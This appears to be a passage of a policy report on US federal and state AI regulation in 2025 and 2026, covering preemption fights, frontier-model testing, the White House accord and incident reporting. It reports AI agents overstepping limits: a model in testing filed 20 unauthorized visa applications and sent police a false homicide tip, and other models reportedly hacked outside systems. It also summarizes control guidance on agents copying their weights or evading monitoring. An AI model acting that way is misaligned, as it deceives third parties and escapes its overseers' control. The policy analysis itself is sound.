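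The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also ends the requirement for companies to write annual impact assessments. Companies must still keep records and disclose their use of automated tools that materially influence important decisions, and they face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The bank in the example would have to disclose that it uses its model, but this law would not require it to check whether the second neighborhood was losing out. Older civil-rights laws would still apply to the bank.

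Colorado's retreat from its original AI law began within the state. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the law in 2024, and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. The Justice Department joined the suit only 20 days before he signed the replacement. The federal threat probably helped people who already wanted a weaker law.

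In October, after the repeal, Colorado's attorney general was preparing rules under the new law while enforcement remained suspended and xAI's suit continued, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

### The different treatment of frontier-safety laws

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law dictates the content of a model's outputs, so the complaint about false results does not apply to them.

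Trump did not name either law in his order, but he addressed laws of this kind through instructions on disclosure. He required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel companies to report information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state standards.

The First Amendment argument against SB 53 has some merit. Courts are more willing to let governments make businesses disclose plain facts, such as a food's ingredients, than express opinions. A company's assessment of how its model could contribute to a catastrophe is partly a judgment, unlike the date of a safety incident. But the company chooses what that assessment contains, and California mostly asks it to publish its own plan and follow it.

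The nearest test case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI also sued over that law, but a court refused to block it, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026 (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The ruling slightly helps SB 53, though a list of data sources is more purely factual than a risk assessment.

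The order threatened both kinds of state law, but in different ways. Trump described Colorado's ban on discrimination as wrong in itself, and told the FTC to explain how federal law already overrode rules like it. He treated disclosure about AI models as something the federal government might require instead of the states. The FCC's proceeding could give companies a single national reporting duty, similar to the one in Biden's order that Trump had cancelled in January. The FCC could also decline to adopt a standard, and its power over AI models is doubtful because Congress created it to regulate communications by wire and radio.

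### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

Under Article VI of the Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties and the laws Congress passes. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only with powers Congress has given them. An executive order does not preempt state law, so the order of December 11, 2025, did not change the legal force of Colorado's law.

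Trump therefore had to work through courts, grants, agencies and a request to Congress, and each route has its own obstacle. In court, the argument that a state law burdens interstate commerce has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state law about AI products sold in that state looks similar to California's pork ban.

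Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but a president cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize. Trump acknowledged this limit by telling the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Five months earlier, the Senate had removed a very similar condition from a bill, which makes it harder to argue that Congress authorized this one.

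On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement. It was due within 90 days of the order (Moriarty, 2026) and came almost four months late. The FTC (2026) argued that a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers an AI system toward ideological goals when they expect accuracy. It said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies into doing this, and that federal law impliedly preempts such a law where the two conflict.

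This kind of conflict generally means a company can't obey both laws. But the FTC concedes in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. If so, the bank could comply with both laws by telling applicants that it had removed addresses from its model to avoid discrimination. The preemption claim would then apply only where no honest disclosure could prevent deception.

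The FTC was also targeting a law that Colorado had already changed by repealing its ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In the same article, Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, described the statement's real effect as "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". That pressure may still lead a company to leave a fixable disparity in place to avoid an FTC investigation, just as a vendor might under the order on "woke AI".

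EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the agency had not shown how obeying a state law could deceive anybody. EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place, and that judging whether an AI system is accurate enough would make the agency an arbiter of speech. EFF's second objection is strongest for political subjects. But the FTC has long punished companies for false claims about what their products do, and an AI system that secretly favored its maker's products would be an ordinary case for it.

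### What the states did next

State legislatures kept pursuing AI laws despite the threats. By mid-June they had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank cited in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Some bills became law. Since October 1, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI was involved, Mills reports. Colorado's retreat fits the prediction of Tyler Thompson, a technology lawyer in Denver, who told Stateline that he expected states to concentrate on narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes, children's safety and companion chatbots.

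Companies have also challenged such laws. In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a federal judge refused on September 4 to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it was enacted to sue. xAI appealed the same day. The judge did not consider whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so the ruling does not show how other AI laws would fare.

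State officials can also act without an AI law. On October 14 the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI under their ordinary consumer-protection statutes. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, they accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. A federal law that displaced only state "AI laws" might not block these suits. The states are enforcing promises about safety on the same principle the FTC uses, that a company must not mislead customers about its AI.

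In November the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, which will lead prosecutions of people who misuse AI and absorb the task force that sues states over their AI laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. Trump had assigned the earlier task force only to challenge state laws.

### The case for one national rule

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, and training 50 versions is impractical. If states' rules differ, the developer has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or withdraw from some states. California could then decide how companies build AI for Texans, who cannot vote in California. The number of rules is also growing. By Reason's count, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more were pending.

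The argument is especially strong for catastrophic risk. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people wherever they live, and the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to test models for this capability. Even a state that regulates well cannot protect its residents from a model built under weaker rules in another state.

The argument for a single national standard is less convincing for discrimination. A bank or an employer uses its software on people in a particular place, and companies already deal with employment and lending laws that vary by state. State experiments can also show which rules work before Congress imposes one on everybody. The burden on start-ups, which Trump emphasized, depends on how a state writes its law. SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

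This is mainly an argument for a national rule, and the 2025 moratorium contained none. It would have replaced differing state protections with ten years of no AI-specific protection. Many state officials accept the need for federal action. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). But a federal framework can either set minimum protections that states may exceed, as many federal laws do, or limit how strict state laws can be.

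A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 came closer to trading federal rules for limits on state law. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the most obvious laws for the federal duty to replace. A state law on how banks and employers use AI might survive because it targets use, not development, though a company could argue that any duty on the makers of hiring software affects both. Congress had not enacted a national AI framework by early December 2026, so state laws remained in force unless a court blocked them or a legislature repealed them.

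## Federal testing of frontier models, 2025 to 2026

The federal government relied largely on a small office in the Commerce Department for its knowledge of frontier models while the administration was trying to stop states from regulating them. The office was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the fall of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

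### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the Biden administration founded the institute in 2023 as part of NIST, with a first budget of $10 million and no regulatory power. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart. NIST lists a joint test with the British as "pre-deployment", meaning the developer gave the testers access before releasing the model. In such a test, government staff try to get the model to do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer system, and report what they found to the developer, which decides how to respond.

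The institute also had a consortium of more than 280 members, including the main AI companies, which contributed research under a standard agreement. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new version of the agreement. In the old one, NIST had asked for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and had encouraged research on how models discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. NIST removed all of this and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

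The change to the agreement is the clearest case of the administration cutting both the AI safety and AI bias agendas, in the same list and apparently with the same edit. It was also a fairly weak measure, because the agreement described what outside partners would work on, and changing it did not stop the institute's own staff from testing models for dangerous abilities.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. In the announcement, he complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", linking the two grievances much as Vance had in Paris. The tasks assigned to CAISI reflected less hostility to testing than his remarks suggest. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and the nonprofit SSTI reports that it would keep making voluntary agreements with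 developers. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name.

The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which has changed little since 2025, directs staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include models that evade their developers' control, fairness, or ideological bias, which NIST had asked the consortium to prioritize three months earlier. The new tasks include assessing rival countries' models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

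CAISI's publications closely followed its new tasks. The evaluations of named models that NIST lists from after the renaming are all of Chinese systems. CAISI may well have tested American models too and kept the results private, as the companies would often prefer.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Federal interest in American models grew after April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. The company gave it to selected organizations so they could fix their software first. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

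On May 21, Trump called off a ceremony to sign an order on frontier models. According to PBS, he told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On June 2 he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a newsletter article (binarybreakaway, 2026), traces the order to Mythos. The order's timing and focus on hacking make that likely but don't prove it.

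Trump did not present this as a change of mind. In the opening of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he again rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and took credit for removing the constraints that Biden had put on developers. He then set up a scheme that works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
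2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They use their early access to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

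Some news coverage describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* summarizes wording that counts them back from the release to trusted partners. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government's access could begin on August 2, 60 days before the public release.

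The May draft had allowed a window of up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The length matters because defenders need time to repair the flaws a model finds. If a flaw in hospital software takes 45 days to fix, a 90-day window would let the government have it fixed before the trusted partners get access, but a 30-day or 14-day window would not. BGR also notes that Trump added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the others must consult. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, was responsible for leading *unclassified* evaluations, so the order moved the decisive tests to the intelligence agencies.

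Trump ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they are sold. The final scheme gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. Developers can release a model regardless of what the testers find.

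According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, taking part in the voluntary testing scheme may still be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks its reputation and the attention of national-security officials. The administration imposed export controls on a new Anthropic model the same month, which gave this argument some support. Those controls come from other laws, so developers had to consider what the government could do outside the scheme. Such pressure is hard to predict, however, and may fall more heavily on a company that is out of favor than on one that is dangerous.

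Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Officials finalized it in August but had still not published it in September, so outsiders could not check what developers had agreed to or how many had joined.

### The September accord

By September, concern had shifted from what people might do with AI models to what AI agents were doing on their own. Agents carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. On September 29, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

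That same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX, another Musk company. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The one-page accord promises "four layers of controls and auditing". Based on the deadlines that followed in December, these appear to be technical controls on the models, an internal team to monitor them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

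Trump called the accord "morally binding". No court can enforce it, and its terms set no penalty for a company that breaks it. An FTC lawyer might argue that a company deceives customers if it advertises its compliance and then does not comply, but that case would be about advertising and would rest on a much older law. The text also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so the companies have some warning that stricter rules could come.

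Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. His praise is consistent with what he said about regulation in his Paris speech, but less consistent with his refusal there to talk about AI safety, since the document his government had just signed was mainly about auditors and safety teams.

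### "Super intelligence" and the demand for incident reports

Trump also signed the September 29 order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. In federal documents, "SI" now means AI of any kind, including ordinary software. CAISI became CAISSI within two weeks, but renaming the center did not by itself give it new powers.

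A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, took over relations with the companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force is separate from the Justice Department's task force of nearly the same name.

The Force soon had to deal with an incident. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. The department had not processed any of them, and no one had broken into its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

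On October 9 the Force announced that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. Its leaders said this was "not optional". They did not cite a statute, say which incidents counted, or name a penalty, and the only document they mentioned was their memorandum with the frontier companies. Curi and her colleagues call this a mandate, a word that fits the announcement's tone better than its legal force. When Biden's officials demanded information, by contrast, they could cite the Defense Production Act.

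CAISSI, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued guidance on the same subject that month, which they called voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices for organizations that train or test powerful agents, and the ninth is "Notify Government." The guidance only recommends reporting, while the other document calls it a "critical national security obligation."

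The guidance is more precise than the demand. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. If an outsider tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies count the action as instructed and treat it as an ordinary attack. The 20 visa applications would seem to qualify if nobody told the model to file them, because the agencies list contacting outside parties without authorization as an example. The guidance also includes a category for near-misses.

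For prevention, the agencies advise developers to do the following, among other things:

- give an agent access only to the tools and data that its task requires;
- restrict it to an approved list of network addresses;
- look for ways in which it could copy its own weights or run without monitoring;
- build a means of stopping it quickly;
- assume that it will often find and exploit weaknesses in its surroundings.

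Researchers who fear losing control of AI have recommended measures like these for years. The 2025 Action Plan omitted evasion of human control from its list of risks, and CAISI's mission statement still omits it. This guidance is therefore the strongest evidence that the administration returned to the whole catastrophic-risk agenda, not only the part about weapons and hacking.

The Force then commissioned a broader report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day work period ending around February 12, 2027.

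In November CAISSI turned to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps people do something they could not easily do alone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests comments on a draft guide until February 22, 2027. A simple uplift test might give a laboratory-planning task to 100 people with no training in biology. Half use only a search engine, and half also use the model. If five people in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the success rates are 10 and 40 percent, an uplift of 30 percentage points. Biden had defined dangerous models partly by whether they made weapons "substantially" easier for non-experts to build. A test like this can measure how much easier a model makes a task, but someone still has to decide how much uplift is too much.

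### Who the testers answer to

As the subject became more important, the center lost some of its independence. The Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier.

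In November the Associated Press reported a similar arrangement, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two anonymous former officials said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two reports support each other, although they may share some sources.

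Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these jobs. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center gets $10 million a year, the same as its first budget and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also running the center.

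The AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim is too broad, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and the guidance from October and November. The more serious gap is in published research on American models, whose developers have the most to lose from bad results. Readers cannot tell whether the center found nothing, was not allowed to examine those models, or withheld its findings.

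### The deadlines of December 3

On December 3 the leaders of the Force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review how well it is complying.

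The controls are supposed to check the models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House's statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording fits the year's incidents quite well. *Alignment*, the term for whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, comes from the research community whose concerns Vance had dismissed as hand-wringing.

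Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting makes the accord somewhat stronger, because anyone can now check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company that hires an auditor on December 31 and gets its report in 2028 will have met the deadline for hiring. Each company also chooses its own auditor and has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Companies have the same incentive in financial auditing, where federal law sets rules for auditors' independence.

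### How the new duties compare with the old one

The table sets these measures beside the reporting duty in Biden's order of 2023.

| | Reporting duty, 2023 | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026, with December deadlines | Incident demand, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies comply? | yes, under the Defense Production Act | no | no | officials say yes, but cite no law |
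| Which companies? | up to about 15, above a computing threshold | developers who volunteer | six signatories | all AI companies |
| What triggers it? | the size of a planned training run or computing cluster | a score on classified cyber tests | signing | an incident |
| What does the government get? | training plans, security measures for the weights, red-team results | the model itself | no regular report among the dated commitments | notice of the incident |
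| When? | before and during training | up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | first steps due by December 31, 2026 | immediately |
| Who does the testing? | the company | the government | the company and its auditor | not covered |
| Dangers named | weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | cyberattacks | models entering systems unexpectedly | unauthorized use of government and other systems |
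| Can officials stop a release? | no | no | no | no |
| Fairness terms | none in the duty, many elsewhere in the order | none in the stated policy or the testing scheme | none reported | none |

If every leading developer cooperates with the June 2026 scheme, the government will probably know more about the hacking abilities of the next models than it would have under Biden's reporting rule. Officials would have read each company's summary of its own tests under that rule, whereas the NSA can now test the models itself, using classified methods that no company has.

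The old duty had two advantages over the new measures. It covered companies that did not want to cooperate, and it began earlier. In 2024, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and kept it for its own research had to report the training run, describe how it protected the weights, and share its test results. Under the June order, sharing is voluntary, and the period for sharing does not start until the company plans a release.

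The model that filed the visa applications was unreleased and still in testing at Anthropic, so a government preview shortly before release might have come too late to prevent them. The duty Biden imposed on developers would not necessarily have caught them either, because it covered test results, not incident reports. An incident-reporting law like California's SB 53 comes closest to filling that gap, but the Trump administration had spent much of the previous year discouraging such laws.

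Biden's Commerce Department sent out its mandatory survey 88 days after he signed the order, while the companies that signed the September accord have 93 days to hire an auditor. The voluntary route is therefore not clearly quicker here, although supporters of self-regulation often say it is, since rulemaking can take years.

### What happened to fairness

None of the measures described here revives the fairness agenda. Trump's stated policy in the June order is to work with companies to harden information systems, protect intellectual property from theft, and cultivate advanced AI (Federal Register, 2026). The Force's October 9 statement (reprinted in full in Curi et al.) concerns national security, government systems and harm from incidents. The ten headings of the October guidance range from technical controls to public disclosure, and none concerns unequal treatment. CAISSI's mission,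 the three subjects of the advisers' report and the December 3 deadlines don't address it either.

The advisers could read "accountability", in the third subject of that report, to cover discrimination by a model, but its pairing with "model control" suggests that the Force was thinking of agents that exceed their instructions. The Force also has no official whose main job is civil rights. Ferguson's agency comes closest, but it had given up disparate-impact cases two months before he helped issue the October statement.

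CAISI's partner agreements dropped the word "fairness" in 2025, but the center could still end up helping to test AI for unequal treatment. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations of AI that agencies buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), and GSA's contract clause leaves the meaning of "bias" open. Nothing published so far indicates that anyone has asked CAISI to do such testing.

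### Reversal or self-policing

Many observers called the June order a change of course. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as a "marked change" from a largely hands-off approach, and Cameron (2026) made the same point in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed the order as an admission by Trump that AI is dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the administration had conceded the need for guardrails after a year of mocking safety concerns. According to California Insider, both men thought the order was too weak. Sanders wanted Congress to act.

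Basu summed up the accord's terms as "police yourselves", and Trump had himself praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks welcomed the accord as a sign that companies were "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". The AP noted in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

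The administration reversed its position on whether the government should concern itself with dangerous AI models. In January 2025 Trump ended the only federal requirement on the subject without explaining why, and by late 2026 the Director of National Intelligence was asking companies about their auditors. Opponents of the catastrophic-risk agenda itself had lost the argument inside the administration, but its opposition to binding rules had largely held, at least until the demand of October 9.

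Whether that position is stable depends partly on how the companies behave. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested in June that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The framework already includes a definition of which models matter, a test, and an official who decides. A law would need to add a duty to submit the model and a power to reject it.

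Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Trump ruled out in June. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law by December 4, 2026.

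## Why both agendas were rejected, and what this says about the distraction argument

By late 2026 the Trump administration had returned to frontier risk but not to fairness. Any account of why it rejected both in 2025 should also explain why only one came back. Four explanations are plausible, and they can all be partly true:

- officials saw both agendas as central control over technology and speech;
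- technology investors and opponents of diversity programs formed a coalition, and each group got what it wanted;
- officials feared losing to China;
- Biden happened to put both agendas in one order, so they fell together.

### David Sacks's argument

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made the fullest case for rejecting both agendas together. He made it around the end of May 2025 in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, an episode of All-In, a podcast he co-hosts.

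Sacks conceded more than Vance had in Paris. He accepted "some nonzero risk" that AI would become a superintelligence beyond human control, and said people should be concerned about it. But he thought strict safety rules could let China win the AI race, because China would not follow them. He also argued that people who want a more powerful government frighten the public into demanding one. A government that controlled AI could use it to control everybody, which he called "probably the single greatest dystopian risk associated with AI".

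He then connected safety to bias. He said government control was the only AI danger for which he had seen "tangible evidence", and pointed to Google's pictures of a black George Washington and to Biden's order, which he believed was meant to require DEI in AI models. He argued that if Trump had not been elected, the government would have picked two or three companies as winners, and they would have put "woke values" into their models in return. According to The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, he later said that even "woke AI" was too weak a term and that the real danger was "Orwellian AI".

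The worry about power is reasonable, because officials who must approve each model before its release can ask for favors in return, and a few licensed companies are easier to pressure than a thousand unlicensed ones. But Biden's order created no license, and Google's own tuning produced the pictures. Sacks had evidence that a company's product was slanted and that the government wanted reports, but no evidence that one had caused the other.

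He also described a network of people centered on Biden's staff, Anthropic, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety work. Some of the ties are real. For example, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, went on to work for Anthropic. But none of the three was a civil-rights organization, so the network could at most explain where the safety rules came from.

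Sacks sounded less worried about catastrophe by December. In Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025), he said the idea that AI would destroy civilization was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". He compared chatbots to a better web search and saw no evidence that they pursue anything except what users tell them to do. Ten months later, Anthropic explained to the State Department why a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications, which was far from superintelligence but was the kind of evidence Sacks had said did not exist.

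### Control over technology and speech

If officials opposed central control on principle, they should have opposed it no matter who held it. Some of the record fits that principle. R Street Institute treated Biden's order and his earlier "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a nonbinding document that covered algorithmic discrimination, as a single policy built on fear of the technology. The administration's later preference for voluntary testing also fits.

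But officials also claimed new powers. Under the order against "woke AI", agencies judge whether a model is ideological, and the December 2025 order tried to move decisions about AI from the states to Washington. In June 2026 the administration went further. It put export controls on two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. Biden's reporting duty did not let officials choose a model's customers.

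Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the result as an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". Khan was likely to prefer Biden's approach. But Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading AI companies, also complained about one-off decisions and asked for a formal process.

The principle also does little to explain Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact, which applies to a landlord who screens tenants by hand as much as to one who uses software. One could revise the explanation to say that officials opposed control by their political opponents. That version fits more of the events, but mostly because it would fit almost anything an administration does.

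### Investors and opponents of diversity programs

Trump's supporters didn't need a shared principle to back both halves of the policy. Investors could want fewer rules on AI companies while others wanted an end to diversity programs, and each group could accept the other's demand. If so, officials should have given different reasons for the two halves, and they did. Trump objected to DEI when he revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and wrote about barriers to innovation three days later. The order on disparate impact does not mention AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks produced the AI Action Plan with Sriram Krishnan, a former investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

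The explanation also predicts trouble when the partners disagree. Sacks's side wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but Republican governors and Senator Blackburn helped defeat it. In May 2026, according to a Fortune headline, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back away from an order on AI, although much of his movement favored regulation. He signed a revised version less than two weeks later.

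Investors did not control what happened next. PYMNTS describes companies that had bet on Trump as "reeling" by the end of June, and says some people in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation. They were also reluctant to press the White House for answers in case it responded with more export controls. The coalition explains 2025 much better than it explains that June, when a new model's hacking ability seems to have mattered more than what investors wanted.

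Differences in political support may explain why only the AI safety agenda came back. Many of Trump's supporters distrusted large technology companies, so officials who worried about dangerous models could find allies among them. No important part of his coalition wanted disparate-impact enforcement restored.

### Competition with China

On the podcast, Sacks put the risk of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30 percent and the risk of losing control of AI at "probably a much lower percentage". At Davos in January 2026, he warned that pessimism about AI could cause America to lose its lead (Fortune, 2026).

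Whether a particular safety rule is worth having depends on how much it changes those two probabilities and how bad each outcome would be, not on the probabilities alone. For example, a rule might lower the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.9 percent and raise China's chance of winning from 30 percent to 30.05 percent. It would reduce the first risk by twice as much as it raised the second, so it would be worth having if a catastrophe were more than half as bad as a Chinese victory. Biden's reporting duty was light and probably had a tiny effect on the race. Sacks's argument is stronger against a rule that delays every new model for months.

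An administration that cared mainly about China would drop policies that slow American developers and keep those that protect their lead. A focus on China fits the Action Plan's research on control and robustness and the government's published tests of Chinese models. It also fits the return of frontier testing, since a model that can break into American networks is a security problem even for people who consider superintelligence a fantasy. It fits less well with the restrictions of June 2026, which delayed American products.

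Chip sales are a harder case. Hewitt asked Sacks why the government would let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Sacks answered that the H200 was no longer a leading chip, that sales would take revenue from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and that Chinese developers would stay dependent on Nvidia's software. He added that China seemed likely to refuse the chips for the same reasons. The argument is coherent, but the sales would give a rival more computing power now in exchange for a commercial advantage later. An official who thought the race would be over in a few years should be reluctant to accept that trade.

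China explains very little of the retreat on fairness. A program that screens tenants in Ohio is not competing with a Chinese one.

### One order for two agendas

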